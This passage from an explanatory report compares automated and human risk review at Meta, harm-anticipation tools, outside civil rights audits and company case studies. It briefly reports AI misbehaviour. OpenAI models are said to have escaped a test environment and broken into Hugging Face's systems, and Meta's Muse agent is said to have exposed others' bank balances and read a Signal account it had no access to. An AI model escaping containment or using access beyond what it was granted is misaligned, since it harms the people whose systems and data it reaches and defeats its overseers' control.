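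Suppose reviewers with only 100 launches to study catch 90% of the serious risks in those launches, and the software catches 25% of the serious risks in the rest. The table compares this case with three alternatives.

| Process | Caught by people | Caught by software | Total of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review all 1,000 in a hurry and catch 60% | 12.0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Teams refer 12 of the 20 to people | 10.8 | 2.0 | 12.8 |
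| Teams refer 12, and reviewers never miss | 12.0 | 2.0 | 14.0 |
| Teams refer 16 of the 20 | 14.4 | 1.0 | 15.4 |

The strongest argument for the automated process is that it does slightly better than hurried human review. If hurried reviewers caught more than 64% of the serious risks, the old process would do better. In the table, referring four more of the risky launches to people helps more than making the reviewers perfect, so money is probably better spent on referrals.

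The software's 25% may seem unfairly low because it covers only the eight hardest launches. They reached the software because the team's answers made them look safe, and software that relies on the same answers will tend to rate them safe too. A company that tested its software on a typical sample of old cases could get a much higher figure and still miss most of these eight.

An overall accuracy figure would not help, because only 8 of the 900 automated launches carry a serious risk, and software that approved everything would be right 99.1% of the time. Audits also help less than they seem to. If auditors pick 50 of the 900 launches at random, they have only a 37% chance of including any of the eight.

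A company can improve this without going back to reviewing everything by hand. It could have a person review every feature for under-18s, whatever the team answered. It could also have software check the code and design documents for things the team didn't mention, such as location data. Neither would reliably catch the violent partner with the phone, because the code contains no information about him.

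### Meta's review in late 2026

The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025) reported that Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team in October 2025. In a memo, Protti attributed the cuts to a move from "bespoke, manual reviews to a more consistent and automated process". CPO Magazine attributed them to AI, but Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* notes that the published parts of the memo mention automation but not AI. Meta had hired heavily and grown fast, so it may simply have replaced disorganised manual work with standard procedures.

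Meta can't abandon review altogether. Its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, included a $5 billion penalty and strict requirements for privacy controls that bind the company until 2039.

*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, March 2026) gives the fullest public description of Meta's current process. Meta has expanded its privacy review into a programme that also covers safety, security and legal requirements and carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year. AI fills in forms, finds the requirements that apply, and scans product proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Protti describes manual work as "the fallback — not the default".

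AI usually does the first pass, while experts check for accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. Scanning proposals and code could catch some launches that a questionnaire misses. If AI fills in the forms, it may notice a use of data that the team forgot to mention, but the team may also accept a page of plausible answers without reading them.

Protti writes that the programme identifies risks earlier and that "the results are clear", but he gives no results. He doesn't state how many reviews finish without a person looking at them, whether experts check every automated decision or only a sample, or how many serious risks the software has missed. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, so it must have enough cases to estimate all three.

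Meta has published error figures for a separate programme, in which AI removes posts that break its rules. It said its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Employees called the change a mess and said the systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported both accounts. Both may be true, because an average can improve while results in smaller languages get worse.

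Meta has also found limits to how much staff work AI can take over. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports that in the first half of 2026 the company considered cutting many teams by as much as 60% and giving their work to AI agents, then dropped the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology fell short of expectations. The plan covered far more than risk review.

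Meta employees have reported problems with the company's AI agent, Muse, of the kind that privacy review exists to catch. Meta released Muse in September 2026, and it had more than 10 million downloads by mid-November. According to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), employees wrote in internal posts that Muse had sent them bank balances that were not theirs. One said it had reminded her about a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had not given it access to. A colleague found that Muse had permission to read notifications on Android phones by default. The posts describe what Muse did, not how Meta had reviewed it, so they don't show whether automation was to blame. A reviewer could have questioned the default setting before launch, but the wrong bank balances may have come from a technical fault that a human privacy reviewer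 would have missed too.

### Software that suggests harms

Language models can also prompt a product team to think of harms before it fills in a questionnaire. In the invented example, this would raise the number of risky launches that teams refer to human reviewers.

One such tool is AHA! (Anticipating Harms of AI), which Buçinca and colleagues described in 2023. For a planned use of AI, it combines ways the system could go wrong with the people it could affect. Each combination becomes a short story without an ending. In a story about the ranking assistant, the software might wrongly give a qualified applicant a low rank, and the ending would describe how this hurts her. A language model and paid online workers write the endings.

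Across five planned uses, the method produced 4,113 examples of harm. The model and the online workers together gave more varied examples than either gave alone. The researchers also interviewed nine professionals in responsible AI, who found affected people and harms they believed they would otherwise have missed. Some worried that the tool replaces thinking up harms with sorting through them. Each use had about 820 examples on average, which would take one person nearly 14 hours to review at a minute each.

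Other tools start from past problems. BLIP collects and sorts unwelcome consequences of technology from online articles. Its developers tested it in 2024 with 15 computer science researchers. With BLIP, the researchers listed more, and more varied, consequences than they could from memory or by searching online. Farsight works while someone is writing instructions for an AI application. *RiskLens* (2026) explains that Farsight finds incident reports whose text resembles those instructions, and uses a language model to suggest uses, affected people and harms, which the writer can edit.

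The test of Farsight is the most relevant to Meta's questionnaire because it measured how well people could identify harms on their own after using the tool. Wang and colleagues (2024) ran it with 42 people who build AI prototypes. Participants got better at identifying harms unaided, and they rated Farsight as more useful than existing guides. A team that has learned to spot harms should give better answers even on a form with the wrong questions.

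ExploreGen, also from 2024, generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories in the EU's AI Act. This is similar to deciding which launches need human review. In studies of facial recognition, 25 practitioners judged 94.5% of its risk classifications accurate. As with the 900 automated launches, the company would need to know whether the errors were mainly dangerous uses classified as safe.

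Studies that rely on volunteers may overstate how well all these tools work. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that people who already care about responsible AI (RAI) are more likely to sign up. Its researchers wanted to reach data scientists who thought the subject had nothing to do with them. They used AI to write short stories about concrete, severe and surprising harms, and tested them with 29 practitioners. Compared with ordinary stories, these led people to spend longer looking for harms and to recognise a wider range of them.

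The newest of these tools, RiskLens, is meant to choose better examples. It ranks past incidents by technical features, by how an organisation operates the product, and by how people use it. This could matter for the ranking assistant, because its dangers are more like those of loan-scoring software than those of a résumé-writing app, even though it shares much of its vocabulary with the app.

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji go too far when they argue that AI can't find new risks at all because it only repeats patterns from its training. A harm that is new to a product team may be well documented elsewhere, and the professionals who tried AHA! found harms they thought they would have missed. The models in the 2023 and 2024 tests were also much weaker than today's. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji make a better point about approval. If a company trains software on its own past decisions, and those were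 too lenient, the software will learn to be lenient as well.

People in the studies listed harms or rated suggestions. The studies did not follow products to launch, so they can't show whether teams change anything after seeing a warning. A tool might warn the ranking assistant's engineers that marking down gaps in employment could exclude women. The engineers would still have to decide whether that was serious enough to delay the launch, when the company will judge them on its success.

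## The case for scrutiny from outside the company

Hiring specialists does not free a company from this conflict of interest, because the company also pays their salaries, controls which data and meetings they can access, and decides whether they may publish what they find. Many civil rights groups and scholars therefore expect staff specialists to find mostly what the company will tolerate, and want outsiders to look for the rest.

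Suppose a company's civil rights lawyer discovers that its assistant for ranking job applicants marks down people with gaps in employment. If the engineers can fix this in a week, she will probably get the fix. But if she concludes that no software should rank applicants, she has to ask the company to drop the product, and she can't warn applicants without risking her job.

### What a company's own staff can object to

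Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, describe how these limits work. They interviewed 17 people who worked on ethics at large technology companies with offices in California, either as part of their job or as a personal mission. Three beliefs common in the industry shaped what these people tried to do:

- Talented people can handle any problem. Companies trusted engineers to judge whether a possible harm was realistic, which also left the engineers free to dismiss it.
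- Social problems have technical solutions. Staff looked for checklists and software tools, which can give the impression that the ethical work is finished.
- The market rewards the best products. Staff felt pressure to propose safeguards that would not hurt profits, and expected colleagues to ignore anything that seemed a pointless roadblock.

One interviewee said that ethics never makes money but "can save you a lot of money". This argument gives a specialist a strong case against harms that could lead to a lawsuit or a scandal, but a weaker one when the people affected don't know about the harm, as with applicants who never learn that software ranked them.

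Companies may also share blind spots. They study one another's public scandals but rarely discuss the products they decided not to launch, so they learn to avoid similar scandals but may overlook everyday harms. A company that hires its specialists from competitors could acquire the same blind spots.

The interviews are better evidence of the problem than of the value of outside audits. Metcalf and colleagues did not compare staff with outside auditors, and they don't propose audits. But nearly all their interviewees named outside pressure as a primary reason their jobs existed. If the interviewees are right, companies might cut these jobs once outsiders stop complaining.

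A company can also influence what counts as a risk before any review begins. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that companies' lists of AI risks use technical terms such as "mitigations", which draw attention to faults in the model and away from people's rights. One of their examples is an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Public discussion focused more on the "rogue" AI than on the people who had designed the test.

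Domino and Weedon don't measure whether such lists cause anyone to miss a harm. The incident also shows that an outsider who accepts a narrow assignment can miss as much as an employee. An independent investigation described several human decisions that contributed to the break-in but treated the company's governance as outside its scope.

### What companies show outsiders

Outsiders often have to rely on what companies publish, such as model cards, which are short documents that describe how a model performs and what it is for. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova held hour-long interviews in 2023 with 19 legal experts and members of civil society groups, asking what they thought of these documents. Each participant read a real example from a company such as Google, Microsoft or Meta.

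Participants found the documents useful in principle but had four main complaints. They said companies wrote the documents for their own needs and left out what affected people would want to know. One researcher, worried that documents on face recognition dealt only with accuracy, said that "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better". Participants also suspected companies of publishing documents mainly about their best models. They thought companies treated disclosure as if it fixed the harm, and that some documents shifted responsibility from the company to its users.

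Selective publication could mislead even a careful reader. Suppose a company has accurate documents on 20 models, five of which have a serious fault, and publishes only ten, all about sound models. An outsider who studies all ten will find nothing wrong. If a regulator picked ten at random instead, the chance of missing all five faulty models would be less than 2%.

One participant blamed legal departments, which worry that a company will be liable if it admits to knowing about a harm. Several wanted safe ways for companies to show them unfinished models while there was still time to change the models.

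The study records what participants believed and doesn't show how often companies hold documents back. Sixteen of the 19 participants were in the United States. The researchers did the study at Microsoft, and some people refused to take part in research funded by a technology company, so the sample may leave out the harshest critics.

### Why critics distrust voluntary promises

In September 2026 the vice president of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, an American advocacy group, wrote that "it's up to these companies to prove they can be trusted." The statement appears in the introduction to *Our Tech, Our Future*, a collection of essays by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, advises employers to test hiring software on their own data and monitor it after they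 start using it. She expects vendors to reveal few proprietary details. If the ranking assistant's customers followed her advice, they would check it independently of the company that built it, with help from their own lawyers and personnel staff.

A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. In CIVICUS Lens' *AI Governance* (2026), Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard, discusses a user of OpenAI's ChatGPT who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI staff banned her account months earlier but did not tell the police. People suing the company allege that some staff recommended reporting her and that leaders overruled them. OpenAI says her activity did not meet its threshold for telling the police at the time.

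OpenAI has since pledged to change its threshold for reporting users. Machado points out that the company could change the threshold again, and that the pledge gives no independent body the power to review its decisions. British Columbia's government got the killer's chat logs only by suing, after OpenAI refused to share them.

### Three ways to examine a product from outside

Civil rights audits, commissioned human rights assessments and the EU's fundamental rights assessments differ in how much they depend on the company's cooperation.

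| Instrument | Who does it | What they may see | Who must act on it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent civil rights audit | Outside experts the company engages | Whatever the company agrees to show | Nobody, unless the company makes a binding promise | When the company agrees to one |
| Commissioned human rights impact assessment | Outside consultants the company hires | Whatever the contract allows, plus what affected people tell them | The company, under the United Nations principles, which no court enforces | When the company orders one |
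| Fundamental rights impact assessment under the EU AI Act | Certain organisations that use a high-risk system | Their own plans and the information the provider supplies | The same organisation, which must also notify a regulator | From 2 December 2027 |

Facebook (now Meta) agreed to a civil rights audit in 2018 after civil rights groups and members of Congress pressed for one. Laura Murphy, a civil liberties advocate, led it with Megan Cacace of the law firm Relman Colfax. Abril (2020) writes in *5 key things Facebook must improve, according to civil rights audit* that Facebook commissioned the audit. Sandberg (2020), the company's chief operating officer, called it independent in *Making Progress on Civil Rights*.

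The final report, *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020), shows that both descriptions have some truth. The auditors gathered concerons from more than 100 civil rights organisations. Facebook assigned them three staff full time and more than 15 others part time. It had not at first promised to publish their findings, but later agreed to under pressure from advocates. The audit covered only the United States and the main Facebook app.

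The auditors' access was limited in some areas, including AI. Facebook was trying out Fairness Flow, a tool that compares a model's accuracy across groups, and a process through which product teams could consult fairness experts. Murphy and Cacace couldn't judge whether these worked, partly because they were new and partly because the auditors lacked full access to the details.

The auditors had no power over Facebook's decisions either. In May 2020 they told the company that three posts by President Trump broke its rules on violence and voting. Facebook disagreed and left the posts up. A staff lawyer might have lost the same argument, but the auditors could publish their objection.

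Meta (2021) later reported that it had carried out 65 of the audit's 117 recommendations and actions. Another 42 were in progress, eight were still under consideration, and Meta had rejected two. Meta's own civil rights team did the counting. The 117 include steps the company was already taking, so the total doesn't show how many changes the audit caused.

A commissioned human rights impact assessment usually covers only part of the company, often a single product. Google, for example, hired consultants to study a tool that recognises celebrities. An assessment can cover effects on people in any country, and the company can order it before launch. But the company also writes the contract, so it can exclude a difficult question or keep the full report private.

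The EU AI Act requires public bodies and private providers of public services to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI, according to the European Commission's *Article 27*. The Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. The requirement also covers some uses in banking and insurance, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy.

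Article 27 requires the organisation to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. The organisation must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them, explain how people will oversee the system, and state what it will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, but Article 27 doesn't make it wait for approval.

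Under Article 27, a city council that wanted to use the ranking assistant would need an assessment, while a supermarket chain generally would not. The company that built the assistant wouldn't need one either, although the council could rely on an assessment the company had already done. The scrutiny therefore comes from outside the company, but the council is still judging its own plans.

The European Union amended the Act in 2026 to postpone the rules for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then can escape the rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil society groups, warns that this encourages companies to release systems before the deadline. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make such older systems comply.

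The amendment also lets organisations copy or refer to relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for some uses of personal data. A council might then not have to answer the same question twice. EDRi fears that organisations will treat the privacy assessment as enough, when in practice it often focuses on data security. For example, a council might record who can open applicants' résumés without checking whether the assistant ranks carers lower.

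The same amendment gives the European Commission's AI Office much stronger powers, mainly over AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model and over AI within very large online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter business premises, examine data, order a company to explain its AI system, and bring in independent auditors, so the company can't decide for itself what an inspector may see. The office can also fine companies that break the rules.

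### What outsiders cannot do alone

Defenders of internal review reply that outsiders arrive late. Suppose an auditor spends two years on the ranking assistant, whose team makes 40 changes a year. By the time she publishes, a test she ran after six months is 60 changes out of date. Murphy and Cacace reduced this problem by publishing two interim reports and raising concerns with Facebook as they arose. But they could hardly have checked every release of a product that changed each week.

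Outsiders lack internal data, but they can sometimes find a harm without it. In March 2019 Facebook settled civil rights claims by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting American housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or postcode. That December, researchers from Northeastern University and the non-profit group Upturn published a study of the new system. It suggested that one of Facebook's tools for choosing an audience could still produce biased results, even though Facebook had removed information about protected groups. Any further fix depended on Facebook, because the researchers could not change the tool themselves.

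Company staff also have to apply an auditor's advice to cases the auditor did not foresee. During the audit, Facebook worked with civil rights groups and the US Census Bureau on a rule against posts that interfere with the census. In March 2020, an advert from President Trump's campaign appeared to break the rule in a way nobody had directly anticipated. Facebook took more than 24 hours to decide to remove the advert.

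Murphy and Cacace concluded that Facebook needed more civil rights experts on its staff. They wanted a team outside the product groups that would be judged on flagging risks, with reviewers who could pause or stop a launch. Meta's civil rights team came out of this outside audit.

Hiring an outsider doesn't guarantee independence. Facebook planned to keep Murphy and Relman Colfax as consultants after the audit, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with the company. They still called its approach to civil rights "too reactive and piecemeal". They had reputations among civil rights groups to protect, and they knew the public would read the report. An auditor's right to publish may matter more than who pays for the audit, although one example isn't enough to establish that.

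### Where the three views part

People who favour specialists, product teams or outside scrutiny could agree that a company needs some of each. They disagree about how much to rely on them, which depends on four questions:

1. Do specialists find harms that engineers with good tests and AI tools would miss? Even if they do, advocates of outside scrutiny expect them to avoid harms that are central to how the company makes money.
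2. What makes collaboration work? Murphy and Cacace wanted civil rights experts on product teams as well as a separate team to review launches. An expert who works beside the engineers learns how the system works, but may find it harder to oppose colleagues.
3. Do findings change decisions? A company can hire excellent specialists and overrule them. If that happens often, giving reviewers the power to stop a launch, or giving outsiders the power to penalise the company, may do more good than hiring additional reviewers.
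4. Do legal staff help or hinder discovery? Burrows wants lawyers involved when employers choose hiring software because they can recognise a breach of civil rights law. The participant in Kawakami and colleagues' study who blamed legal departments saw the opposite risk, that a lawyer who fears a lawsuit will discourage the company from admitting what it knows.

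## What specialists have found that product teams missed

Meta, Airbnb, Google and Twitter have each published cases in which specialists explained a harm, measured it or helped to fix it. But the specialists were seldom the first to notice the harm, and users, outside researchers and civil rights groups often noticed it earlier. Most public information about the specialists' role comes from the companies that paid them.

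### Harmless topics in a demeaning pair

In 2021 Facebook's software tagged a video of Black men with the word "primates". The company's new civil rights team was at the forefront of getting it to apologise publicly and find out why this had happened, according to Axios' *Meta's civil rights chief aims to "turn the knob" for good*, which interviewed the team. The case suggests that civil rights staff can make a company take a harm seriously. It doesn't show whether they can find harms that product teams miss, because Axios doesn't say who noticed the tag.

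The tag "Primates" is accurate on a video of chimpanzees, but on a video of Black men it repeats an old racist insult. Meta (2023) describes the general problem as topics that are harmless alone but offensive when a recommendation system pairs them, particularly when one topic is a group of people.

A recommender can make such a pair without anyone intending it. It typically assigns topics to each post, then suggests other topics that its model links to them because they share words or visual features, or because the same people click on both. If racist jokes in the training data often pair two topics, the model may learn that connection.

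Testing each topic alone misses offensive pairings. In a hypothetical recommender with 1,000 topics, a reviewer could read the whole list in an afternoon and remove anything offensive, but two topics that are offensive only together would both pass. The 1,000 topics make 499,500 pairs, and reading them all at five seconds each would take about 694 hours. An accuracy score doesn't help much either, because it counts "primates" on a video of Black men as one wrong tag, the same as "gardening".

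A civil rights specialist who knows how people insult each other can shorten the search. If 50 of the topics concern groups of people and 100 concern things that bigots associate with them, such as animals, crime and disease, the specialist has only 5,000 pairs to check, which takes about seven hours.

In 2022 Meta formed a team from civil rights, engineering, AI research, policy and product to study these associations in several of its systems. The team built and reviewed a knowledge base of interest topics so that engineers could target the harmful pairs more precisely. A crude rule against pairing apes with people would also hide a Black zoologist's videos about gorillas. By March 2023 Meta had some fixes in place, according to *An Update on Meta's Civil Rights Progress* by Austin, who led the civil rights team. Neither the update nor Meta's post states how many harmful pairs the team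 found, who recognised them, or how often they appeared before and after the fixes.

Engineers could also have learned from Google, whose photo app labelled Black people "gorillas" in 2015. Former employees said in a news report in the AI Incident Database that Google missed the problem because it had not asked enough employees to test the feature before launch. Their explanation supports using more testers more than hiring lawyers. After 2015, an engineer could have added this pair to a test without special training. Specialists have more to offer on pairs that haven't yet made the news, such as videos of a Roma festival followed by recommended tips on avoiding pickpockets.

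The civil rights team designed Project Height to raise such questions early in a product's development. Meta had begun work on it by November 2021 and had started a pilot by March 2023. Because product teams carry out the assessments, Project Height is closer to a specialist's checklist than to a review by specialists. Austin's update doesn't name any product that the pilot changed.

The update does include a new count for the outside audit that led Meta to create the team. Of the audit's 117 recommendations and actions, 97 were either complete or being treated by Meta as ongoing work. The 2021 figure was 65, but it covered only completed items, so Meta may have finished far fewer than 32 between the two counts. It had declined six, up from two.

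### Estimating race and evening out housing adverts

Civil rights groups, academics and regulators had asked Meta to examine whether its products treated racial groups differently, but it lacked the data on users' race that it needed. *Race Data Measurement and Meta's Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products* (Austin, 2021) announced two ways to measure such differences.

One is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates race from a person's surname and postcode using US census statistics. In its standard form the calculation is:

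P(race | surname, postcode) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(postcode | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the results for all races must add up to 1. For example, suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a certain postcode contains 0.03% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its white residents. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 for Black and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for white, so someone with that surname and postcode has a 67% chance of being Black. The method is often wrong about individuals, and Meta uses it to produce totals for large groups.

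The other is a voluntary survey, which Meta began offering to American Instagram users in 2022. The polling company YouGov ran it, and three universities and a privacy company, Oasis Labs, held the answers in encrypted pieces. In a simple version of this technique, software turns each "yes" into four random-looking numbers that add up to 1, and each "no" into four that add up to 0. Each organisation gets one of the four numbers, so none can tell a yes from a no. The organisations then add up the numbers they each hold and combine their totals to learn how many people said yes.

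Engineers can do this mathematics without a civil rights lawyer, but they are less able to judge whether the people concerned would accept a particular way of measuring race. Meta consulted civil rights groups, privacy experts and regulators on how best to measure differences in people's experiences. Meta's January and March 2023 updates don't include the results of the Instagram survey.

Meta did put the surname method to use in advertising. Even if a landlord asks Facebook to show an advert to all adults near a city, the audience can be lopsided. Clothing shops, for example, may bid more for women's attention, so that the landlord's advert loses those auctions and reaches mostly men. Meta's Variance Reduction System tries to correct this while the advert is running:

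1. It measures the age, sex and estimated race of the people who have seen the advert so far, as group totals.
2. It compares them with everyone in the audience the advertiser selected.
3. If the two differ widely, it changes who sees the advert next. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to learn which changes narrow the gap.

Meta's system doesn't receive any individual's age, sex or estimated race. Meta launched it in the United States for housing adverts and planned to extend it to job and credit adverts.

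Outsiders had identified this harm years earlier. The 2019 study by Northeastern University and Upturn suggested that one of Facebook's audience tools could produce biased results, and in January 2022 civil rights groups told a federal appeals court that Meta's advertising still discriminated. Meta built the new system as part of a settlement with the Justice Department after the US government sued. Meta says its civil rights team has been "integral" to its responsible AI work, and the team may well have improved the design. But the government had given Meta a strong reason to act whatever its staff advised. In its public accounts of harmful associations, Meta mentions no lawsuit and gives much less detail about what changed.

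### Airbnb's measure of who gets a booking

Airbnb, the home rental platform, has published better data than Meta. A civil rights audit examined discrimination on the platform in 2016, and in 2020 the company launched Project Lighthouse with civil rights and privacy organisations to measure it. The main measure is the booking success rate, the share of US guests whose reservation goes through after they click "Reserve".

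Airbnb assesses guests' perceived race from their first names and profile photos. For the 2021 figures, it did this for a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests, according to Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022). Perceived race is a sensible measure because hosts who discriminate act on what they think a guest's race is.

Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* compares 2021 with 2023. The success rates in the table are Airbnb's, and the failure rates are calculated from them.

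| | Perceived as Black | Perceived as white | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, 2021 | 91.4% | 94.1% | 2.7 points |
| Success rate, 2023 | 94.8% | 96.2% | 1.4 points |
| Failure rate, 2021 | 8.6% | 5.9% | Black guests failed 46% more often |
| Failure rate, 2023 | 5.2% | 3.8% | Black guests failed 37% more often |

Airbnb emphasises that the gap in success rates nearly halved. Progress was slower when measured by failure rates. Bookings by Black guests still failed more than a third more often than bookings by white guests, and much of the narrowing came from fewer bookings failing for everyone. Both descriptions are correct, but a Black guest can better judge how much worse her chances are from the failure rates.

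Lighthouse also suggested a cause that an overall booking rate would not show. Guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews from earlier stays, and guests without reviews were less likely to get a booking. Airbnb responded by making it easier for guests to get a review when a friend had made the reservation. It also let more guests use Instant Book, which doesn't require the host's approval. Some hosts had limited it to guests recommended by the host of every past stay, and Airbnb replaced that requirement with a broader one.

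Airbnb also made pending requests more prominent, so hosts left fewer of them unanswered. None of these changes requires identifying a prejudiced host, which makes the finding more useful than a bare statistic. A civil rights specialist would look for this kind of problem, in which a rule about reviews looks neutral but affects groups differently.

It is hard to tell how much any of this narrowed the gap. Airbnb credits the improvement "in part" to its changes, but it made more than 535 updates to its service over three years and doesn't publish a comparison with guests who did not get a particular change. The measure also leaves out people who stopped using Airbnb after earlier rejections, because they never click "Reserve".

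The contribution of Airbnb's anti-discrimination team is better documented than that of its counterpart at Meta. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's method, which privacy researchers, an economist, a specialist in privacy law and staff of civil liberties groups reviewed. The results still come from Airbnb itself. Laura Murphy, who led Facebook's audit, praises the 2024 update in her introduction to it, but she has worked with Airbnb since 2016.

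### Google's celebrity recognition tool

In Google's case, reviewers raised the harms before the product launched. Google Cloud wanted to sell media companies a tool that finds celebrities in their films and programmes, frame by frame. It commissioned a human rights impact assessment. Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit that advises companies, summarises the result in *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019).

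The assessment dealt with questions that have little to do with whether the software recognises faces correctly:

- Nobody agrees on who is a celebrity, so the database could include children or people who never sought attention. Google decided to include only people whose main profession involves voluntarily being the subject of media attention.
- A celebrity may not have given meaningful consent. Google planned a way for celebrities to opt out.
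- A customer could run the tool on footage from security cameras. Google decided to sell it only to vetted companies in entertainment, media and sport, and only for professionally filmed material.

An accuracy test would not have raised any of these. A tool that recognised every face perfectly would be even better suited to surveillance.

These were intentions in 2019, but Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) reports that the product team adopted the recommendations and that customers cannot add faces to the database, even for private use. Google's *Respecting rights* adds that the assessment encouraged product managers to think about product challenges in a new way.

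The case doesn't show whether BSR found risks that Google had missed or mainly turned familiar concerns into specific limits on the product. BSR writes that it and Google Cloud identified the issues together. Google already considered facial recognition so sensitive that it had never made it generally available, and its own review team included human rights specialists, lawyers, ethicists and user researchers.

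Google paid for the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. Google tested the tool's performance separately, and BSR did not review the data, so it could warn that such a tool might recognise some racial groups more accurately than others but couldn't say whether this one did. BSR also pointed out that Google knows little about how customers use the tool after buying it.

Six months later, a journalist at the research group AlgorithmWatch reported a harm in another part of Google's image software. Google Vision had labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned person's hand a "gun", but had given a similar picture with a light-skinned person the label "electronic device". Kayser-Bril (2020), in *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises*, quotes the company calling the result unacceptable. Google said it had found objects mislabelled as firearms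 across a range of skin tones, and adjusted the software. Carefully assessing one feature evidently did little to protect people affected by another.

Google has since weakened the pledge behind these reviews. In 2018 it ruled out technologies whose purpose violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It now promises due diligence to align its work with those principles. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* criticises this change as a significant erosion.

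### Twitter's cropped photographs

In 2018 Twitter, now called X, started using a "saliency" algorithm to crop photos, so that people could see more posts at a glance. The software predicted where a person would look first, based on eye-tracking data, and centred the preview on that point.

Twitter had tested the software for bias before launch. *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) explains that testers put two faces from different groups into one image and recorded which face contained the point the software scored highest. They ran 200 trials for each pair of groups, such as white and Black or male and female, and found no racial or gender bias.

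In September 2020 a white university employee noticed that Twitter's preview kept showing his face and hiding his Black colleague's, no matter which photo he added first, according to the BBC's *Twitter finds racial bias in image-cropping AI*. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image cropping* (2021) identifies him as Colin Madland, a PhD student. His post went viral over a weekend, and other users began running their own tests.

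Twitter then studied the software again. Two of the researchers came from its machine learning ethics team and the third from a team that improves its models. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, paired photos of celebrities 10,000 times for each comparison. An unbiased model would pick each group about 50% of the time. Twitter's picked women over men about 58% of the time and white people over Black people about 54% of the time. It picked white women over Black women 57% of the time, and white men over Black men 52% of the time.

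The original test was too small to find a bias of this size reliably. With 200 trials, chance alone can move the result by about seven percentage points either way, compared with one point for 10,000 trials. If the software really picked white faces 54% of the time, a 200-trial test would have about a 20% chance of producing a statistically significant result. If the true rate were 58%, the chance would be about 60%. Any competent data scientist could have fixed this by running more trials, so the small sample is an argument for better testing.

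The choice of pictures also mattered. One user ran 92 trials with faces on a plain white background and found that the software favoured Black faces. It favoured white faces in the celebrity photos, most of which had dark backgrounds. Yee and colleagues suspect that the model responds to contrast, though they call the evidence inconclusive. A team could run thousands of trials and still get a misleading result if all its pictures came from the same kind of source.

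Besides running a larger test, Yee and colleagues identified a problem with the design itself. The software always centres the crop on the single highest-scoring point, so when two people in a photo have almost identical scores, a tiny difference can remove one of them from the preview entirely. Everyone who posts the same photo gets the same crop. Even if engineers adjusted the model until it removed Black and white people equally often, the person posting would still have no say in who was cropped out.

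They therefore recommended replacing this kind of cropping. Twitter agreed in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) that cropping "is a decision best made by people". It had begun showing standard photos in full on phones, with an accurate preview for the person posting.

Of these cases, this is the best example of an insight that a better bias score would not have provided. But the study may not have caused the change, because Twitter had already said in October 2020, seven months before it published the results, that it was working to rely less on automatic cropping. The public complaints probably influenced that decision more, while the study gave the company a better reason for it.

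The researchers also checked a complaint that the software focused on women's bodies. In 100 celebrity photos of men and 100 of women, they found no more than three per group with a crop centred away from the head, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt. Finding no evidence of a suspected harm is useful too, although the problem could still affect kinds of picture that weren't in this sample.

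In July 2021 Twitter announced a contest that invited outsiders to look for further harms in the same software. Entrants found that it favoured people who looked slim and young and had light or warm skin, according to PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Algorithm Found to Favor Photos of Young, Pretty White People* (2021). They also found that it cropped out elderly and disabled people, and writing in Arabic. Twitter's researchers had missed these biases despite months of work, the right expertise and full access to the model. They had concentrated on race and gender, which users had already complained about.

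### What the experiments compared

A company case can't show what the product team would have found alone. A controlled experiment could test this by giving similar products to teams with and without specialists. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed ran controlled experiments of any kind. Two relevant experiments show how much tools, data and advice can help, but neither compares teams with and without specialists.

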